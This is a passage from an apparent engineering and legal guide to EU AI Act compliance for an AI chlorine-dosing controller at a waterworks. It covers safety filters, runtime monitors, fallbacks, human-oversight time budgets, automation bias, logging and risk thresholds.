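The guarantee weakens when the model is wrong. If the pump delivers 20% more than the filter specifies, the dose of 6.8 becomes 8.16 and the concentration reaches 5.14. Engineers can allow for this by tightening the limits. If they know that the prediction is never off by more than 0.15 mg per litre, they require the predicted value to stay below 4.85. The filter then cuts the dose to 5.3, the faulty pump delivers 6.36, and the concentration ends at 4.96. However, the filter also interferes on days when the pump works perfectly, and the guarantee holds only if the prediction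 error stays within 0.15 mg per litre.

The model also leaves out the chlorine that the river water uses up, so the filter overestimates how much remains. This reduces the risk of an overdose but raises the risk of an underdose, so the lower limit needs its own, larger margin.

Delay causes a different problem. Suppose chlorine takes one step to travel from the pump to the tank. If the controller sent a dose of 8 ten minutes ago and the tank is at 4.8, the concentration will reach 5.12 whatever the filter does now. A filter that checks only the next command would have acted too late. Engineers therefore calculate a value function, which gives the smallest safety margin the system will have in future if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

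$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{s \ge 0}\ l(z_s)$$

Here $z$ is the state, including the dose already in the pipe, $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and $l$ is the safety margin at each future step. For the upper limit, $l = 5 - c$, so in this example $V = -0.12$. A negative value means a violation is already unavoidable, so a filter has to act while $V$ is still positive. This method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, requires too much computation for systems with many variables, and it needs equations that nobody can write for a robot that steers by camera.

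### Learned safety filters

Researchers have therefore begun to learn the filter from data. They train a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then learn the value function from situations the model generates. Errors in the world model can end up in the value function, so the filter may rate a dangerous action as safe.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter as it runs. After each step, their method checks how far the earlier safety estimate was too optimistic compared with an updated one. If such errors become frequent, it demands a larger margin before letting the ordinary controller act, and otherwise switches to a learned safe controller. They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only images, with 25 runs for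 each version:

| Version | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Steps under the safe controller | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed margin | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive margin, strictest setting | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter cut unsafe steps by 93%, but the car also reached 86% fewer goals, and most of that loss occurred with the fixed filter. A step counted as unsafe when the learned value function rated it unsafe, so the filter was evaluated partly using its own ratings.

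The researchers describe their guarantee as soft because it limits how often the filter's safety bound is wrong only over a long run. The user sets a target error rate, 10% in the strictest version, and the bound will be wrong in no more than about that share of steps. The theorem allows a higher rate over a short run. With the adaptation rate from the study's simpler driving test, the bound could be wrong in as many as 33 of the dosing plant's 144 steps on the first day. A wrong bound does not necessarily lead to an overdose, but the supplier could hardly use this guarantee as evidence for ROB-1, which allows one failure in a thousand sensor faults.

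Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a deeper weakness in this and similar methods. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as expected. Some existing filters check whether several predictors disagree. Because all the predictors had learned from drives without the zone, their disagreement stayed low even though they were all wrong. Huriot and colleagues' method compares one learned estimate with another, so a wrong model can pass if it is consistent with itself. Both types of filter let the car hit an obstacle.

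Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next observation. When the gap widens, their filter considers a larger set of possible states and acts on the worst of them. In the slippery zone, it steered away early enough. The method resembles the backward-looking estimation that Ullrich and colleagues proposed. Cao and Bansal report that it significantly reduced failures in simulation and on hardware while the robots still completed their tasks.

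The theorem covers how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's allowance, so it does not directly limit collisions. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which the engineers used to set the largest error the filter will allow for. An unfamiliar hazard can break that assumption, although the experiment suggests that the filter may still help.

Learned filters have also worked outside simulation. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a test of one in a real car while a person tried to race around an oval track. The filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees), slowed the car before a turn, and kept it on the track when the driver misjudged a bend. These few episodes show that the filter can run on a real vehicle, but they don't show how often it would fail.

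A one-line equation describes the dosing plant's physics, and engineers can check the simple filter against it, so the plant does not need a learned filter. A neural network would offer little benefit and introduce model errors that are harder to bound.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A filter needs to know the current state, and for many AI systems that state comes from another neural network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors, each of which could reject an image:

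- An operating-range monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the approach for which the engineers designed the system.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with the training images.
- A model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with those that had accompanied correct detections in training.

On 2,212 ordinary test images, the results were as follows, each as a share of all images:

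| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating range | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also discarded about 39% of the images the network had read correctly (31.1% of all images, out of 79.8%). Dario and colleagues conclude that the remaining availability is too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and the network was small, so better versions of both would probably improve the figures.

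A high detection rate can also be misleading. When the researchers added the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, including the 18.4% that the network got right. For a landing aircraft, rejecting them all amounts to switching the function off, which is useful only if the crew has another way to find the runway.

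Results for robots are somewhat better. *ReAP* (2026) combines a detector that looks for signs of failure in the current situation with a predictor that estimates the risk of the next action, and raises an alarm if either flags a problem. On real robots, it achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) of 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.800 for picking up cubes and 0.900 for stacking plates, where guessing would score 0.5. The detector took about 10 milliseconds per check and the predictor 81, compared with 67 for the robot's own control model. Both are fast enough for a ten-minute control step, but a fast-moving robot may have to act before the predictor finishes.

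At the dosing plant, the engineers can write most input checks by hand. Fixed rules are enough to catch a reading that never changes, a flow outside 150 to 500 cubic metres an hour, or a jump that the mixing tank makes physically impossible. The engineers can then use the learned monitor for patterns that no simple rule describes. The acceptance thresholds set how many alarms it may miss or raise falsely.

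### When stopping is dangerous

The Act's recital refers to safely interrupting operation. Some systems, which engineers call fail-safe, can be interrupted safely. In Flehmig and colleagues' hydrogen project, for example, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps, which leaves the ship in a safer state. A shutdown is also costly and disruptive, so the researchers want the AI system to warn operators early enough to avoid one.

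Stopping the chlorine pump is safe only for a while. With the tank at 2 mg per litre and no new chlorine, the concentration falls by a tenth at each step and drops below 0.2 mg per litre after 22 steps, or about three hours and 40 minutes. From 0.5 mg per litre it takes only 90 minutes, and less if the water is using up chlorine. Like an aircraft, the plant has to be fail-operational, which means it keeps working after a fault, though perhaps less well.

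Official guidance on automatic shutdown can mislead engineers. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, says a system should alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. Its examples are a tool that ranks employees for promotion and one that looks for false police reports, and both can be switched off without endangering anyone's health. Stopping chlorination at the dosing plant could make people ill, so a sensible reading is that the AI controller should shut down while chlorination continues.

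The supplier therefore changes the monitor's hold so that a conventional fallback takes over the pump instead of leaving it at its previous rate. The fallback uses only the flow meter and adds 4.5 mg of chlorine to each litre of incoming water. If the flow drops from 500 to 150 cubic metres an hour, the fallback cuts the rate from 2,250 to 675 grams an hour, so the overdose in the hazard analysis cannot recur in that form. Clean water keeps all 4.5 mg per litre, and storm water that uses up 4 mg keeps 0.5 mg, so the chlorine level stays in range in both cases.

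The fixed dose leaves little margin below the upper limit of 5 mg per litre. In clean water, a pump that delivers 12% too much would eventually push the concentration above that limit. A dose of 3 mg per litre would tolerate a far larger pump error but would be too low after a storm. The supplier could let the operator choose between two settings, but the operator might choose the wrong one in an emergency.

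### Fallbacks and consistent performance

A plant that often runs on its fallback uses more chlorine than necessary, and customers may notice the taste. Fallbacks also create a legal tension, because a system with a fallback has at least two levels of performance by design. Testing under Article 9(6) must ensure that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and according to *Recital 74*, such systems should perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

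The Act cannot mean that every fallback breaks the consistency rule, because Article 15(4) names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A reasonable interpretation is that the system must be consistent in achieving its purpose. The dosing system's purpose is to keep the chlorine within range, and the fallback helps it do so more consistently, even though chlorine use varies. The supplier should describe both modes in the instructions, set performance limits for each, and state how often it expects the fallback to run.

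This argument has a limit, because the provider can no longer say that the system performs its intended purpose if a filter keeps a car away from obstacles but the car rarely reaches its destination, or if a monitor rejects 39% of the runway images that the network read correctly. People also tend to switch off a safety mechanism that constantly interrupts their work.

Frequent switching between the AI controller and the fallback is also a hazard. If the monitor's score hovers around its threshold, control may pass back and forth every ten minutes, with the dose jumping each time. Engineers therefore usually set a stricter condition for returning control to the AI than for taking it away. At the dosing plant, the AI controller could resume only after six normal steps in a row or with operator approval.

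### Shared blind spots

Two safety mechanisms offer much less protection than expected if the same cause disables both. Suppose three networks vote on each decision and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000. If all three learned from the same data and make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 1 case in 100, as often as a single network. This happened on a small scale in the slippery-road experiment, where predictors with the same training agreed on the same mistake.

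Tests under normal conditions can make monitors look more independent than they are. On Dario and colleagues' ordinary images, three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, close to the 51% or so that fully independent monitors with the same individual detection rates would have caught. Under the heaviest noise, however, the model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images, although the network was wrong on 81.6%. This monitor uses the network's internal values, so noise that corrupts those values can disable the monitor along with the network. The out-of-distribution monitor uses the raw image and reacted strongly to the noise, but it also misses errors. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, which barely affects brightness, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors together caught less than a third of those errors.

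Ordinary computing redundancy does not solve this problem. AESIA's guide explains Article 15(4) mainly through data backups, restore procedures and servers in several locations. Those measures keep a service running when a data centre fails, but a second data centre running the same model on readings from the same frozen sensor would calculate the same wrong dose.

Sensors need the same attention as models. The filter at the dosing plant relies on a chlorine sensor. If the sensor freezes at 3 mg per litre while the true concentration is 4.8, the filter allows any dose up to 23, so it passes the requested 8 unchanged and the water reaches 5.12 mg per litre. In the hydrogen project, a conventional logic controller triggers the shutdown independently of the AI, so an error in the AI cannot stop it. However, the controller and the AI can receive the same sensor data, so a faulty hydrogen sensor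 could give both a wrong reading.

The supplier can look for such overlaps by listing what each part depends on:

| Part | Instruments | Source of its rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller | Chlorine sensor A, flow meter | Past plant data |
| AI monitor | Chlorine sensor B, flow meter | Separate data, including nights when the tanks fill |
| Safety filter | Chlorine sensor A, flow meter | Engineers' model of the tank |
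| Fallback | Flow meter | Fixed dose per litre |
| Cut-off | Chlorine sensor C | Fixed limit |

The flow meter appears in four of the five rows. If it sticks at 500 cubic metres an hour while the real flow is 150, the controller overdoses and the filter miscalculates the dose per litre. The monitor may detect the rising chlorine with its own sensor and hand over to the fallback, but the fallback would pump 2,250 grams an hour into 150 cubic metres of water, or 15 mg per litre.

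Only the cut-off would still work, because it stops the pump when the reading from its own sensor approaches the limit. The chlorine left in the tank then gives an operator some hours to act. The supplier also adds an inexpensive check that compares the flow meter with the rising level in the city's storage tanks, because the level gauges there are the only relevant instruments that no other part of the dosing system uses.

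## Designing human oversight and logging

Several of the dosing plant's safety mechanisms ultimately rely on an operator to fix the problem. For instance, after the cut-off stops the chlorine, someone has to find the fault and restart dosing before the concentration falls below 0.2 mg per litre. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically.

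### The operator as a controller

In STAMP, a person overseeing a machine is a controller, like the software, and can fail for the same reasons. The operator needs the authority to change what the machine does, feedback on what it is doing, a correct understanding of its state, and enough time to act. The table compares these needs with the text on the *Article 14* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu.

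| Need | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The person can decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it | Who may use each control, and what still limits a manual dose |
| Feedback | Suitable interface tools, and the ability to monitor operation and detect anomalies | Which instruments supply the display |
| Correct picture | The person can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias | How the person learns the true state of the water |
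| Time | Nothing explicit | How long each step takes, and whether the total is short enough |

Authority is the best covered of the four. The requirements for a correct picture all concern the AI system, not the water, where an overdose would occur. An operator could understand the controller perfectly and still be wrong about the chlorine level if the display and the controller both rely on sensor A. The supplier therefore shows the readings of all three chlorine sensors side by side and highlights any difference between them.

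Paragraphs 1 and 3 at most imply that an operator must have time to intervene. Paragraph 1 uses the word "effectively", and paragraph 3 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". If an operator can reach a stop button only after the overdose, the button meets the need for authority but doesn't protect anyone.

Under Article 26(2), the waterworks, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. *Human Oversight*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the Act, finds a similar requirement implicit in Article 14, because alarms and explanations are useless to someone who cannot interpret and act on them. The July 2026 amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, did not change Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 but softened the general duty to promote AI literacy among staff. Companies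 must support it but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The supplier should therefore state in its instructions what an operator of this plant needs to know.

### A time budget

Suppose the plant is running on its fallback in clean water, with 4.5 mg of chlorine per litre in the mixing tank. The pump's speed control jams, so it adds 9.5 mg to each litre of incoming water whatever the software commands. The safety filter cannot help, because it can only change commands. After one ten-minute step, the concentration is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 5 mg per litre, which is the upper limit.

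An operator can prevent the breach only if

$$t_{detect} + t_{notice} + t_{decide} + t_{act} < t_{breach}$$

The supplier estimates each term:

| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The concentration reaches 4.6 mg per litre and sets off an alarm | 2 |
| Noticing | The operator, busy with another task, reads the alarm | 5 |
| Deciding | The operator checks a second sensor to rule out a false reading | 4 |
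| Acting | The operator closes the valve on the chlorine line | 1 |
| Total | | 12 |

The valve closes two minutes too late, when the water contains about 5.1 mg per litre. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that someone is in the control room, while the agreement behind ROB-1 gives the operator an hour to reach the controls. If the estimates are averages, many real responses will also take longer.

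A louder alarm might help operators notice within two minutes and cut the total to nine, but a single phone call would use up the spare minute. They could also save time by acting without checking a second sensor, but then every false alarm would interrupt disinfection.

The stop therefore has to be automatic. A cut-off set at 4.9 mg per litre triggers after about eight minutes. The valve closes a minute later, and the concentration peaks at about 4.95. A cut-off at 4.6 would trigger sooner, but it is so close to the fallback's normal level that ordinary sensor noise could set it off.

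Once the valve has closed, the remaining chlorine takes about five hours to fall below 0.2 mg per litre in clean water, and less time after a storm. That is enough time for a person to find the fault, switch to a spare pump and restart dosing.

The operator also supervises the cut-off's limits. The limit of 4.9 works for faults that add at most about 14 mg per litre of incoming water, so it would be too high if the waterworks installed a much stronger pump or if the valve became slower with age. Someone has to notice such changes, test the cut-off regularly, and investigate if it starts to trigger every week.

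### Whether an automatic stop satisfies Article 14

On a strict reading, this arrangement does not meet Article 14. Article 14(1) requires that natural persons can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, and Article 14(4)(e) requires that they can intervene in its operation or stop it. A person who always responds two minutes too late does not effectively oversee this fault. Article 15 already covers automatic fail-safes, so Article 14 would add little if they also counted as human oversight.

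The permissive reading relies on paragraph 3, which ties oversight to the system's autonomy and context, and on paragraph 4, which requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis published by In Principle, distinguishes between monitoring a specific automated process and high-level control of the system as a whole. For example, a person with high-level control of an AI system that decides on pay rises would check that the results stay within a set level of parity rather than review individual decisions. The dosing plant's operator would likewise supervise the limits and decide whether to use the system at all.

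A comment in the online discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* suggests that organisations could use automated mechanisms to check that human oversight remains available and effective. As a forum comment, it has no legal weight.

The permissive reading is more convincing for fast hazards. Some power grid faults develop in seconds, so if a person had to be able to stop every dangerous fault in time, no AI system could control a grid, even if automatic protection handled those faults better than any person could. Yet the Act lists critical infrastructure as a high-risk use, not a prohibited one. The committee drafting the European standard on human oversight also seems to expect hazards that are too fast for human intervention. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that draft, includes the headings "Reaction timeframe"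 and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

But the operator must actually be able to supervise the limits. If the display doesn't show the cut-off's limit, or the operator has no authority to lower it, the arrangement fails on either reading.

The supplier gives the operator two buttons. The first, a stop button, switches off the AI controller and transfers dosing to the fallback, because Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state" and a plant without chlorine is safe for only a few hours. The second closes the chlorine valve, for faults such as the jammed pump.

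The operator can override both the AI controller and the fallback, but the cut-off still applies to manual doses. This eases the conflict between ROB-1 and the override. An operator who trusts a frozen display can still raise the dose, but the cut-off, which has its own sensor, will close the valve before the water becomes dangerous. The design is compatible with Article 14(4)(d), which gives people control over the AI system's output, because the cut-off is a conventional switch and doesn't force anyone to accept what the AI proposes.

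### Whether people catch the errors

Even with enough time, an operator may miss a fault because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The operator may overlook a problem the system hasn't flagged, or follow its advice despite other evidence against it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the classic experiment, which resembles work in a control room. Eighty students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. The gauges were always accurate, so both groups had access to the correct information.

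Professional experience only partly protects against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
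| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor was given six written cases. Half the doctors could consult a language model's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment, even though consulting the recommendations was voluntary.

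None of these people was running a waterworks, and the researchers made errors far more common than they would be in a good system. Rare errors may be harder to catch, though, because people get used to the system being right. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to question AI output and still scored lower, which also exposes a weakness in Article 14(4)(b). It only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias.

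Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these interfaces reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least. At the dosing plant, the operator could enter a diagnosis before seeing the monitor's. This is reasonable in the hours after a cut-off but would waste time during a fast fault.

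### Who takes the blame

Critics object that oversight duties can shift blame to people who have no real chance to intervene. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 government policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

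In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on a safety operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

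The case doesn't fit the objection perfectly, since the investigators thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash. But they also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is usually right.

Defenders of oversight reply that it can be designed and tested like any other safety mechanism. The time budget supports this view. It showed before release that the operator could not stop a jammed pump in time, so the supplier gave that task to the cut-off. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green also wants evidence that oversight works.

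Human oversight is difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist based on Article 14 is simple to use, but a provider could complete it without reducing any risk. The list could also grow indefinitely, adding items such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. The JRC expects standards to define criteria for testing whether oversight measures reduce risk, including tests with people where necessary.

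At the dosing plant, the supplier can run unannounced drills on a simulator during ordinary shifts. Operators would face jammed pumps, frozen displays and false alarms. The share of false alarms should match the real plant's, because people respond more slowly to alarms that are usually wrong. The supplier would time each step of the budget and record whether the operator chose the right action. It would also repeat some faults with the monitor's diagnosis hidden. If operators do better without a wrong diagnosis than with it, the difference measures automation bias. The drills are expensive, and the results may not apply to new staff or other waterworks.

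Good tests don't prevent operators from being blamed unfairly. Suppose the cut-off fails and the operator closes the valve 12 minutes after the pump jams. An investigator who sees only the log may conclude that the operator was slow. The supplier should therefore keep the time budget in the risk file and state in the instructions that operators are not expected to stop fast overdoses by hand. According to a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The waterworks can do so safely only if the supplier has kept the manual mode and the fallback.

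### The oversight standards

The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still unfinished in autumn 2026. DIN published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Its headings divide oversight into three categories:

- retrospective review
- intervention after an alert
- continuous monitoring

The dosing plant needs all three because its operator responds to alarms and watches the limits, and its managers review past events. Other headings cover overload, testing for automation bias, and "Limitations on residual risk" where the deployer has to carry out the measures. The last heading suggests that there will be a limit to how much risk a provider can pass to the deployer's staff.

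Older guidance can point engineers to the wrong document. In December 2025, AESIA described prEN 18229-1 as a draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split it into three parts, and part 1 now covers only logging.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also a draft. It entered its ballot on 24 November 2025, and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development in July 2026. It will offer guidance, and according to the JRC, documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

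The European drafts may become standards faster than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced a temporary measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if its public enquiry ends positively. The committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version. If the committee uses this route for prEN 18229-3, the enquiry draft will be a better guide than usual to the first edition, but that edition may still contain known defects.

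### Logs as feedback

The display gives the operator feedback within minutes. Logs give slower feedback to waterworks managers and the supplier, who can use them to compare many events. If one alarm took nine minutes to notice, that may be bad luck, but if the average over a year is nine minutes, the time budget's estimate of five minutes was wrong.

Article 12, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of operation. The Act doesn't list these events for most systems. The JRC suggests a minimum that includes timestamps, software versions, and users' actions and decisions.

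CEN's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, derives the events to log from the risk analysis. The provider takes each hazardous situation it has identified, meaning one that exposes people, property or the environment to a source of harm, and works out which events would help someone analyse it. The kind of harm determines how much traceability the system needs. The first criterion in the draft's table is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs "until the harm can be identified and attributed".

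For the dosing plant, the supplier can take most of the events from its STPA:

| Scenario | Events to log |
|---|---|
| The monitor intervenes while the flow is falling | The controller's proposed rate, the monitor's decision, the flow, and the rate sent to the pump |
| A chlorine sensor freezes | No change in the reading for an hour, and the readings of the other two sensors |
| An operator overrides the fallback because of a false reading | The values on the display, the override command and the resulting dose |
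| The pump jams | Commanded and measured pump rates, and the times of the alarm, acknowledgement, cut-off and valve closure |

Many logging systems record only changes, so a frozen sensor would not appear in the log. CEN's definition of an event avoids this by including expected changes that do not occur.

The draft's definition of traceability is less complete. It requires logs that let an authority or provider verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. In the hazard analysis, the monitor's hold caused an overdose although every part worked as specified. Logs of that night could meet this requirement without explaining the overdose, particularly if they contained only the monitor's inputs, which did not include the flow. The supplier therefore also logs which information each part did not receive.

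Logging one record per control step gives 144 records a day, or one every ten minutes. That is easy to store but too coarse to show whether an operator took two minutes or seven to notice an alarm. The system should log each alarm and command to the second and save detailed readings from the minutes before and after. All the clocks must agree, or an operator may appear to have acknowledged an alarm before it sounded.

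Logs provide feedback only if someone reads them. The supplier names an engineer to review them every month, and some patterns in the logs will lead to a new risk assessment after release.

The draft entered its public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, which would leave six months before the duties for Annex III systems apply. The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 specifies the technology and the European standard connects it to the Act. Complying with ISO/IEC 24970 alone would therefore not be enough for a presumption of conformity.

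### Logs and data protection

Detailed logs help investigators, but they can also record people at work. The dosing plant's logs show when each operator noticed an alarm and what they did next. The supplier's list of losses already includes the misuse of such records to rank or dismiss staff (L-3). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it.

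The AI Act does not override these rules. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26(6), according to the aai-institute.

CEN's criterion for irreversible harm makes the conflict worse. An infection from underdosed water may take weeks to appear, and health authorities may need a year to trace it to the plant. The supplier would want the logs kept for at least that long, while a data protection authority could ask why the waterworks still has every operator's response times.

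At the dosing plant, the supplier can resolve most of the conflict by separating process data from the log of human actions. Chlorine readings, flow rates and pump commands don't identify anyone, so the waterworks can keep them for many years. In the log of human actions, the system replaces each name with a code, and someone outside the operators' chain of command holds the key. The waterworks deletes the key after a fixed period unless an incident is under investigation. Written rules limit who may look up a name and for what purpose, and the system logs each lookup.

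Identifying operators by code gives them weak protection in a small team. If only three operators work at the plant, anyone with the shift schedule can match the codes to people by the time of day. For routine reviews, the supplier can instead report monthly averages for the whole team and delete exact times from events that caused no harm. This makes near misses somewhat harder to study, which matters because they are often the only warning before an accident.

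Separation is much harder if the AI system's input is about people. A recruitment tool's logs may have to include applicants' CVs to show why the tool rejected someone, and an applicant may not suspect discrimination until long after the decision. The provider could store a protected copy of the relevant features instead of the full CV, but an investigator might later need a detail that the provider left out.

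## Setting acceptance thresholds and producing the evidence

The dosing plant's supplier has designed the safety mechanisms and must now show that they are good enough. Article 9(8) and CEN-CENELEC's draft risk standard both rely on probabilities, which STPA does not produce. Nancy Leveson deliberately left them out because she held that design errors and harmful interactions have no meaningful failure rate.

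### The case against probabilities

A pump's maker can count how many of 1,000 pumps fail in a year because pumps wear out, but software does not. In the hazard analysis, the monitor's design caused it to order the wrong hold, and it would do so again whenever the flow fell that sharply. How often that happens depends on how quickly the city's storage tanks fill, so an engineer who had never thought about the tanks could not have estimated it.

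*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) criticises the risk matrix, a table that ranks events by severity and likelihood. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was redundant and the software development rigorous. Leveson objects that a duplicate computer has the same design flaws, and that careful programming does not correct a wrong requirement. An STPA of the same helicopter found realistic scenarios leading to every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable.

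The other example is a naval vessel. The project relied on the official assessment to put it into service and ignored an STPA of its positioning system. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. According to Leveson, the accident sounded like one of the scenarios in the STPA.

Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from projects that her own group analysed. A single collision cannot prove an estimate wrong, since improbable events sometimes happen. The explanation of why estimates go wrong is more persuasive than the cases. Assessors tend to use hardware failure rates because they have them, assume that operators will respond correctly, and judge an event unlikely if they cannot easily imagine how it would happen.

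### The case for numbers

Without numbers, the supplier cannot tell whether a second cut-off would improve safety more than a better sensor, and an authority cannot tell whether a supplier has been careful or is merely confident. Aviation engineers have long written safety requirements as rates. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* illustrates this traditional approach with a requirement that limits unintended braking of all wheels late in the take-off run to 5 in a billion flights.

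*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes bringing this practice to AI. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then use a statistical tool called RoMA to show that the system stays below that rate. RoMA takes an input, such as a photo of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extended version averages the results over many photos and adds an error margin. Neither version needs access to the network's internals.

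Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They add that the developer can calculate the number of samples in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. For an error margin $t$ and a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, it requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

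With $t = 10^{-9}$ and 99% confidence, $n$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ photos, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to check at a million photos a second. A margin of 1 in 1,000 needs 2.3 million photos, which is feasible. The example also mixes units, because the limit is per hour while the tool measures failures per altered photo.

Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits of the certificate. Its formal guarantee holds only if the scores follow a normal distribution, and it does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the specified range. If nobody listed a rapidly falling flow among the conditions, the dosing plant's monitor could pass with an excellent score.

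### Using both

STPA can therefore supply the list of conditions, and statistical tests can measure how often the design violates a constraint under each one. Levy and Perl's "risk budget" multiplies each failure rate by how often its condition occurs and adds up the results. For breaches of the chlorine range, the dosing plant's budget might look like this:

| Scenario from the STPA | Times a year | Share that ends in a breach | Breaches a year |
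|---|---|---|---|
| A chlorine sensor freezes | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| The flow drops sharply | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| The pump jams at high speed | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 0.008 |

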